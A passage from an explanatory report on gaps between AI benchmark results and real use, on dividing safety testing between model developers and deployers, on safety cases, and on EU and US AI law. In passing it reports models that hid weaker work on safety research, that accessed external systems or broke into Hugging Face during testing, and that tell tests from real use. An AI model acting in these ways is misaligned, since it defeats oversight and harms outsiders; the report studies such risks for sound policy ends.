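Whether advice is safe can also depend on who receives it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether skipping breakfast is a good way to lose weight. A cautious yes might be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with diabetes who takes insulin. An evaluator who sees only the question and the answer can't tell which person asked.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with different levels of vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with one of these profiles.

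| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 4 for health, about 5 for money |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The test without profiles overstated safety for the most vulnerable users and, if anything, understated it for the least vulnerable. An average over all users could hide this. If 90% of users had low vulnerability and an average rating of 5.5, and the other 10% were highly vulnerable, the overall average would be 5.25. That is slightly better than the rating without profiles, even though one user in ten would get advice rated "somewhat unsafe".

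Users may close only part of the gap by telling the model about themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues included up to five facts from each profile in the questions, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating o3 gave without seeing the profile. Asking users to choose more relevant facts might not help much, because the facts people said they would mention were mostly the ones professionals considered important.

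No human expert checked o3's ratings, and nobody acted on the advice. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured that they found the same pattern across three models and two subjects. But o3 rated every answer, and a judge that marked answers down whenever a profile listed problems would produce much the same pattern. The study is good evidence that a rating depends on what the evaluator knows about the user, but weaker evidence about how much harm the advice would do.

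### Getting it right every time

A company that gives a model the same job thousands of times needs it to be consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, grouped into families of four similar ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and a family of similar questions, the average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. If each model had up to four chances and needed only one success, all five would score 100% on the families. The models evidently could answer the questions, but not reliably.

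A single-try score therefore overstates how far a company can rely on a model. But Kelly and colleagues wrote the exam to find failures, keeping a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so consistency on ordinary easy questions should be higher than 85.8%. Questions that required looking at a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An application that handles only text would avoid most of these errors, while one that processes photographs of damaged cars might face more of them.

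### Whole projects

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared work by models and professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people in nearly all the sectors tested. Models did best when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations where someone has to work out what a client really wants.

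Soon afterwards, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent matched a professional on only 2.5% of whole freelance projects. They collected 240 real projects, including architectural designs, animations and games, each with the client's brief and the finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

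Someone who had relied on GDPval would have greatly overestimated how well agents could do these projects. But the two benchmarks cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included a lot of design, audio and video, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on software, research and writing, which models were already better at. The move from short tasks to long ones therefore explains only part of the drop from near parity to 2.5%.

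Using an AI model to mark the projects would have created another gap. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human evaluators gave GPT-5.5 a score of 6.3%, while an AI judge gave it a score almost three times as high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was flawed. A judge had to inspect the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaw, and AI agents are still poor at that kind of work.

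### Where tests understated what happens in use

In most of these comparisons, models look better in tests than in use. But many of the studies were of beginners, vulnerable people or unusually demanding projects, where we would expect such a gap. There is less evidence of models doing better in use than in tests.

Time is one possible reason for such a gap. Zhang and Knight's team point out that a test which asks each question once may underestimate what a person can do by spending hours with several models and checking their answers against each other. Their own results mostly showed the opposite, since the models alone often beat people using them. But those people were novices, and someone who knew the subject could ask better questions and recognise more mistakes.

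A company that builds a good application can get more from a model than a standard test would suggest, as with GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease testing, the company's models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Ordinary benchmarks don't include problems like these. But a launch announcement is a collection of successes, so it's hard to tell how often similar attempts fail.

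The Remote Labor Index may also understate how useful agents are to someone who works with them. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, and they gave no credit for work that fell short of the professional's. In ordinary use, a designer could correct an agent's draft or send it back with comments. The automation rate would be the same whether a rejected project could have saved the designer several hours or was worthless.

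An evaluator can underestimate the risk of dangerous uses by assuming that a model's safeguards will stop people. In the written biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards. The study didn't compare this with the same models' scores on refusal tests, so it doesn't show how wrong such tests would have been. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability that later appears in use.

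### Have better models narrowed the gaps?

AI agents have improved very quickly at completing whole projects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A conclusion drawn from the original 2.5% was badly out of date a year later, but the best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

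Newer models aren't automatically better at this work. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below much older systems. Leading a general ranking doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job either. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. Last February, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch later tested six models, including the two that led its general capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

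Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is for real work. Benchmark designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and choose tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. A better model does not by itself fix these problems, but it may do real work well enough that they matter less.

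Consistency has improved as well. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress on the exam over six months. Consistency also varied widely among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly all could solve every family of questions at least once in four tries, scoring from 98.5% to 100%, but when they had to be consistent, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The best models were ahead mainly because they could repeat their successes, an advantage that a test counting only the best of several tries would hardly have detected.

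Progress is much harder to judge when the test involves people using the model. The medical trial used models from 2024 and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so neither measures how much today's models would help. A model can also become more useful while the gap grows between its own score and the score of people using it. For example, a model might get 60% of questions right alone while people using it get 40%. If its successor gets 95% and people using that get 60%, they have gained 20 points, but the gap has widened from 20 points to 35.

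A newer model might recover some of the performance lost in the medical trial by asking participants about symptoms they hadn't mentioned, then explaining which of the possible conditions was most likely. Developers can train a model to do both. Finding out whether that would lead people to better decisions would take another trial with human participants, because the simulated patients in the first trial did not reliably predict how people would do.

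## What should be tested on the model, and what in each application?

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can't rely on the developer's test results alone, but it can't repeat all the developer's tests either. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, three safety engineers at the University of York, suggest a way to think about dividing the work. They use "upstream" for safety work on the model itself, such as testing whether it would explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" work is on a product in its setting, which safety engineers have traditionally done.

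One of their examples is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it might touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, maintenance staff are most at risk, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers couldn't choose between these precautions by examining the robot alone.

### What each side can learn from the other

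A downstream engineer starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose, and works back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. The engineer then designs the pump so that no single fault can produce the hazard. Upstream, developers mostly start by testing what a model can do, then train it further or add safeguards if they don't like the results.

McDermid and colleagues think upstream evaluators should pay more attention to context and to how several faults can combine. Whether a model's jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on what a successful jailbreak would let someone do in a particular product. This applies even to a rate in the tens of percent, which looks terrible by the standards of safety engineers, who may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation.

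Downstream engineers need to know what models can do and how they tend to fail, and they need to keep testing as the models change. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe general types of failure, which engineers would interpret for each product. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from those in training. An engineer working on a self-driving car could ask whether German road signs differ from French ones in meaning or size, and whether the car would detect them in time.

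Engineers already have a method for asking such questions, the hazard and operability study, in which they examine a system using guide words such as "omission" and "other than". For a tool that writes medical notes, "omission" might suggest a missing medicine and "other than" a wrong one. McDermid and colleagues say that extending this method to general-purpose models is still speculative.

### Parts made before anyone knows their use

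The car industry has a procedure for assessing a part before anyone knows which car it will go into. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The maker writes down assumptions about the car and develops the part to fit them. A carmaker that wants to use the part must check that those assumptions hold in its own design and, if they don't, analyse the effect of the mismatch (*Certify the Uncertified*, 2022).

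This is an established way to develop microcontrollers, the small computers that control parts of a car, according to *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018). But it can require a lot of testing. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) says the maker should verify the part in every configuration or justify leaving some out.

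McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult to analyse even an electric motor without knowing which car it will go in, in a project that one of them advised. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one at each rear wheel, one at every wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. If a motor cuts out at speed, a car with only one motor loses power, but a car with one at each rear wheel may pull to one side. The motor's maker has to analyse all these arrangements, which is harder than analysing a single planned car.

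A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its developer to verify it for all of them, but it would still help if the developer wrote down the assumptions behind its tests. The developer could say, for instance, that it tested the model on English documents of up to 50 pages, with a person reading every answer before acting on it. A hospital that keeps its records in Dutch would then know to test the model in Dutch.

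### One cause, many failures

Engineers often protect a system by adding a backup, but the backup is useless if it fails at the same time as the original. In a common cause failure, one problem makes several parts fail together, as when a flood stops both a pump and its spare. In a common mode failure, several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software.

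A general-purpose model can cause both kinds of failure. If a developer's update introduces a fault, every product that uses the new version could have it on the same day. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed together. Someone who tested only the railway's system might conclude that, if it failed, passengers could fly instead.

Shared faults can also weaken safeguards in which one model checks another's work. Suppose a model omits a medicine from 100 of every 10,000 notes it writes. If a checker with unrelated weaknesses misses 5% of these omissions, 5 faulty notes get through. But if the checker is the same model with a different prompt, it may overlook a medicine for the same reason the first model did. If it misses 60%, 60 get through. Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem, because models trained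 on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. The company building the product therefore has to test the two models together.

### From a model's score to a decision about a product

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) describes the reasoning behind a product decision as a chain of five parts: a risk in the product, a test for that risk, the evidence from the test, the claim that the evidence supports, and the decision. Each step from one part to the next needs an argument. The "illusion" is the appearance of safety created by treating a test result as proof of more than the test measured.

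Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds, and the risk is that it will pay the wrong person. A test that gives the agent credit whenever it reports a completed refund would be a bad test for this risk, because it doesn't check who owns the account or whether any money moved. An evaluator would have to look at the shop's ledger afterwards.

Now suppose that the model's developer ran a better test in a simulated shop, and the model handled 99% of requests correctly. Palia and colleagues use the term "evidence transfer" for the argument that such a result still applies to the real product. Many differences could undermine it:

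- The shop's **instructions** might tell the agent to keep customers happy.
- Its **tools** might return error messages that never appeared in the simulation.
- Its **permissions** might allow refunds of £500, when the simulation stopped at £20.
- Its **users** would include fraudsters who try again after every refusal.
- The **consequences** would be worse, because a mistake would cost real money.
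- Its **safeguards** might help. If a clerk had to approve every refund, many of the agent's mistakes would never cost the shop anything.

A product can inherit a model's weakness but fail at a different rate than the model did in tests. Palia and colleagues want evaluators to record what is the same in the test and the product, what differs, how the differences could affect the result, and which future changes would require a new test.

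The amount of evidence the shop needs depends on the decision. One confirmed refund to a stranger is enough reason to fix the agent, even if nobody knows how often this happens. To choose between two agents, the shop would have to test both under the same conditions. Estimating its losses is harder. If testers try 100 tricks and 5 work, that doesn't mean 5% of refunds will go wrong, because the testers were looking for tricks that work and most customers won't try any.

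Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, base their argument on experience and earlier research and illustrate it with 12 types of product. They haven't tested whether their proposed record, a 13-section form, improves decisions, and they acknowledge that companies could fill it in without thinking.

### Safety cases

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Other industries, including railways and offshore oil, adopted them after their own disasters.

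Critics point out that there is little robust evidence that requiring safety cases makes an industry safer. Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

The simplest safety argument for a general-purpose model is that it can't do the harmful thing, even with no safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue this for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the argument goes from a broad claim to a test result:

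1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It can't help a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. It can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentice's level on a set of capture-the-flag challenges.
4. The test results show scores below that level.

Each step depends on an assumption. The second claim supports the first only if the developer has considered the easiest ways to cause harm. The third claim supports the second only if failing the challenges is a good sign that the model couldn't help with a real attack. The results support the third claim only if the evaluators got the model's best performance. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must remain incapable even if people modify it after release.

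Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. The researchers suggest that future safety cases could give each claim a probability. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

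In 2024, they thought it very unlikely that current models could deliberately underperform in a test. That is much harder to assume now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

Some developers can no longer argue that their best models lack the ability to hack. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, so it has to argue that its restrictions will prevent serious attacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm from the claim that it is capable but restricted. However, it counts refusal training as support for the first claim. Refusal training fits better under the second, because fine-tuning can undo it.

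Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced models concentrate too much on the decision to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to cover a model's whole life, from before training until the developer retires it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) supports their view. It reports that OpenAI tightened its research controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, which a safety case for release alone would not have covered. But a model's design doesn't determine what it learns, so its developer has to rely on tests more than an aircraft maker does.

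Strong evidence that a model can't do something is especially useful to companies that build on the model, because the finding should hold whatever prompts they write, provided that the developer tested the model with tools at least as good as theirs. A hospital, for example, has little reason to repeat a developer's test showing that a model can't help someone make a weapon. Evidence that a model does something well is harder to apply to a particular use, so the hospital still has to test how well the model summarises patient records, even if the developer has shown that it summarises documents well.

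### A hospital tool that drafts discharge notes

When a patient goes home, the hospital sends their family doctor a discharge summary explaining what happened and what to do next. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a tool that drafts the part describing the hospital stay. The University Medical Centre in Groningen, in the Netherlands, supplied the records and ran the study. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, chose the model and wrote the prompt, which it keeps confidential.

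The researchers compared 292 drafts with notes that doctors had written for the same patients in April 2025. Two clinicians from a group of eight scored each pair without knowing which note was the draft. They gave up to five points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the drafts and the doctors' notes.

Although the totals were equal, the drafts scored higher for conciseness and lower for completeness. That difference matters for safety because a missing medicine could harm the patient, whereas a wordy note wastes only a little of the family doctor's time. Twenty drafts (6.8%) scored 2 or lower for completeness, and five of those left out medication details. Both clinicians trusted the doctor's note in 95.5% of cases but the draft in only 85.3%.

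The clinicians found no invented information in the drafts, but they couldn't see the full patient records, so they could have missed plausible inventions. Even if they would have caught every invention, finding none in 292 drafts is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, about 11 of the notes for the 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week could contain invented information.

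The researchers turned off editing to judge the drafts alone. In normal use, doctors must review and edit each draft, so the study doesn't show how good the final notes would be. If 6.8% of drafts for 1,065 patients were seriously incomplete, doctors would have about 73 to fix each week. If they fixed nine in ten, about seven would remain seriously incomplete.

Doctors might not fix many omissions, because an omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that turn spoken consultations into notes, warns about users relying on these tools too much. The hospital has to test the doctor and the tool together, as with the people who used chatbots for medical advice. Mehri and colleagues are studying the edited notes separately.

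NHS England expects a safety case from the supplier and another from the organisation using the product. Leaving legal responsibility aside, the tests for a discharge tool could be divided like this:

| Stage | What to find out |
|---|---|
| The model's developer can establish once for each version | Whether the model could enable severe harm; how often it omits or invents facts when summarising long documents; how well it handles Dutch |
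| The hospital must test itself | Whether drafts based on its own records give the right medicines and doses in each department; whether doctors correct bad drafts; whether each note reaches the right patient's record |
| Must be repeated when the model is updated | The developer's tests; the hospital's tests on a fixed set of past cases; tests of any automatic checker working with the new model |
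| Only monitoring in use can reveal | Whether doctors check less carefully after months of good drafts; very rare errors; whether patients come to harm after going home |

Updates may be the hardest part to manage. The hospital couldn't choose the model, and Epic could replace it with one that writes better notes overall but leaves out different things. Repeating the study would take 1,168 readings, since two clinicians read both notes for each of the 292 patients. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes expert review as too slow and expensive for routine testing. A hospital could instead keep 100 past cases, each with a list of facts that the note must include, and test every new version on them. Clinicians would then read the drafts that failed and a sample of the rest. Epic would have to announce each update in advance so that the hospital knew when to run the tests.

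Some errors are too rare to find reliably with a test of practical size. An error that occurs in one note in 5,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing among 292 test cases, but at this hospital it would happen about once every five weeks. NHS England tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Family doctors may be the first to notice a missing medicine, so they need an easy way to tell the hospital. The hospital should send these reports to Epic, which can compare them with reports from other hospitals.

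## What does the law require of models and of applications?

Safety engineers can suggest how a model's developer and the companies that build on it should divide testing, but only the law can require either to test. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for applications. The United States relies on state laws and voluntary agreements.

### How the AI Act came to cover models

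The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act regulated AI systems according to their use. It set strict rules for systems that screen job applicants but not for spam filters. Companies could build both on the same general-purpose model, for which the proposal had no rules.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how this changed. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, was among those that pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council of the member states' governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took up the idea in 2022, and late that year the governments agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. (A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it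 on the market.) The European Parliament proposed separate rules with several tiers in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

Slovenia made its suggestion a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. This supports Uuk against critics of the EU, who often say that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. Uuk is not a neutral party, because his organisation gave one of the early warnings. The Parliament made its proposal after the release, however, so ChatGPT may well have affected how strict the final rules were.

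The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

| Who has the duty | Main duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
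| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft and attack | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | Manage risks, check data quality, allow for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of a high-risk system that is part of a regulated product, such as a toy | Much the same | 2 August 2028 |

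Providers of free, open-source models have only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which can be dangerous even before it is attached to anything.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of 27 July 2026) classifies a model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has these capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, single calculations such as multiplying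 two numbers.

A common approximation for this total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. With 18 trillion tokens, it would need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, just over the threshold. The two models would probably have much the same abilities, but the presumption would apply only to the second. The main advantage of the threshold is that a developer can calculate the total before training starts, without running any tests.

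The computation threshold is outdated. Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that many models had probably passed it already, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached similar capabilities with less computation. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more models would probably pass it within months. The definition is relative to the most advanced models, so its standard rises as they improve, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, and the July text still has $10^{25}$.

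A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include benchmark results and the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact because of its reach. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, systemic risk grows with both capabilities and reach (European Union, 2024). Reach matters because a fault in even a mediocre model could affect thousands of products at once.

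Computation is an even worse guide to the effects of fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, which would take a tiny fraction of that computation, and the model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the examples.

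### What the provider has to find out

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess risks from the model's development, sale and use.

The details are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. It is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. More than 20 companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

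That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but as a signatory it has agreed to assess manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

The chapter tells them where these risks might come from:

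- **Capabilities**, such as carrying out cyberattacks, planning over long periods or escaping human oversight.
- **Propensities**, such as a tendency to deceive people, break the law or resist changes to its goals.
- **Other features of the model and its release**, such as its tools, its number of users, the amount of human oversight and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

Three things contributed to AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 could write malicious code, it was more inclined than most models to use such code against outsiders, and it had internet access.

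For each risk, the company evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance, which are defined at least partly by capabilities. Testers have to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

The company must normally also use independent outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searches and finds no one qualified. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) points out that there are few qualified evaluators, so the second exception could become important.

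He also wants every company to report its results in the same format, including the model version, the evaluators' access and the elicitation methods. Without those details, a regulator could easily misread a result such as GPT-6.2 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, which depended heavily on the software around the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties applied to providers for a year before anyone could penalize violations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It also oversees applications that developers build on their own models. National authorities oversee most other applications, so they would generally oversee a product like Epic's discharge tool, which runs on another company's model.

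According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems.

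Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access to a model without its safeguards. However, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code or as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which could help keep test questions secret so that the provider can't train its next model on them.

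When the Commission hires outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors in the previous 12 months. The AI Office is also developing a scoring system for evaluators that companies hire themselves. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July and published a European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, in October. A workshop in January 2027 will cover "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company for an extended period with access to its staff, documents and unreleased models.

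The AI Office may struggle to do all this with its current staff. Forty of its 140 employees work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a research model OpenAI had never released had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. She argues that companies can't assume such models are exempt. Article 55 refers to risks from development, which supports her argument. If she is wrong, a model could cause serious harm before the main duties to evaluate it apply.

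### The delay for high-risk applications

The rules for high-risk uses were also due to apply in August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were not ready and national authorities were not yet in place.

The EU's AI Act was first drafted to regulate applications, but its duties are now enforceable for the makers of models and not yet for most high-risk applications. Until December 2027, a company can sell a new CV-screening tool in the EU without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although discrimination law still applies to the employers who use it.

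If a company already has a high-risk system on the market when the rules take effect, it generally doesn't have to comply for that system until it significantly changes the design. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. The hiring studies are a reason to count it, since bias varied considerably between models doing the same task.

### The United States

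California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether such a model could enable critical harm, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

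A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but requires less. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Other states have regulated uses. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 that regulates high-risk systems in many fields.

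Federal testing has relied largely on agreements with developers. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the Trump administration at first opposed such oversight but changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In May, CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

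The government has also stepped in more forcefully. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that in June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. The order applied to the models regardless of how customers used them.

### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues argue that the law should generally target what people do with AI and what happens as a result. Hiring tools, credit scores and tenant checks all inform decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and privacy, and one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common, so a rule for the model as a whole tends to rely on features such as its size or training computation, which are easy to measure but often predict harm poorly.

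They think such rules cover both too much and too little. A computation threshold might include a harmless climate model but miss a bot that spreads misinformation and needs little computation. Companies can also find ways around such rules. EU rules on genetically modified crops applied to one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky.

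Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on technical features only if three conditions hold:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

The AI Act avoids some of the objections to compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose only if it can generate content such as language, so a climate model would not qualify however much computation it took. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

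More broadly, Wang and colleagues treat computation and capability benchmarks alike as "technical proxies", but most of their examples concern computation. A developer could stay under a computation threshold by training more efficiently. That wouldn't help with a capability test, because the more efficient model would still break into the test network. The developer could test the model half-heartedly, but regulators can respond with outside evaluators and rules on elicitation.

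Uuk's history suggests another reply. The EU started with the approach that Wang and colleagues recommend, which is to regulate uses. After two years of trying to make that work, its negotiators concluded, perhaps wrongly, that it couldn't deal with a model whose risks aren't tied to any single use.

Lawmakers can also combine the approaches. Wang and colleagues suggest that sexual images of real people made without their consent might justify a rule about the technology, such as compulsory filters in image generators. The EU's amendments of July 2026 banned AI systems intended to make such images, with effect from 2 December. The ban also covers other systems if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images and lack reasonable safeguards. Developers can choose the safeguards, including filters, cleaner training data and training the model to refuse. The rule is about a consequence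 but obliges the provider to change the technology. Because it doesn't name a technique, it should be harder to get around than the rules on crops.

### Do severe misuse risks meet the conditions?

Biological weapons easily meet the first condition. They are already illegal, but punishing someone after an epidemic has started would be too late. Wang and colleagues accept this reasoning for catastrophes in general.

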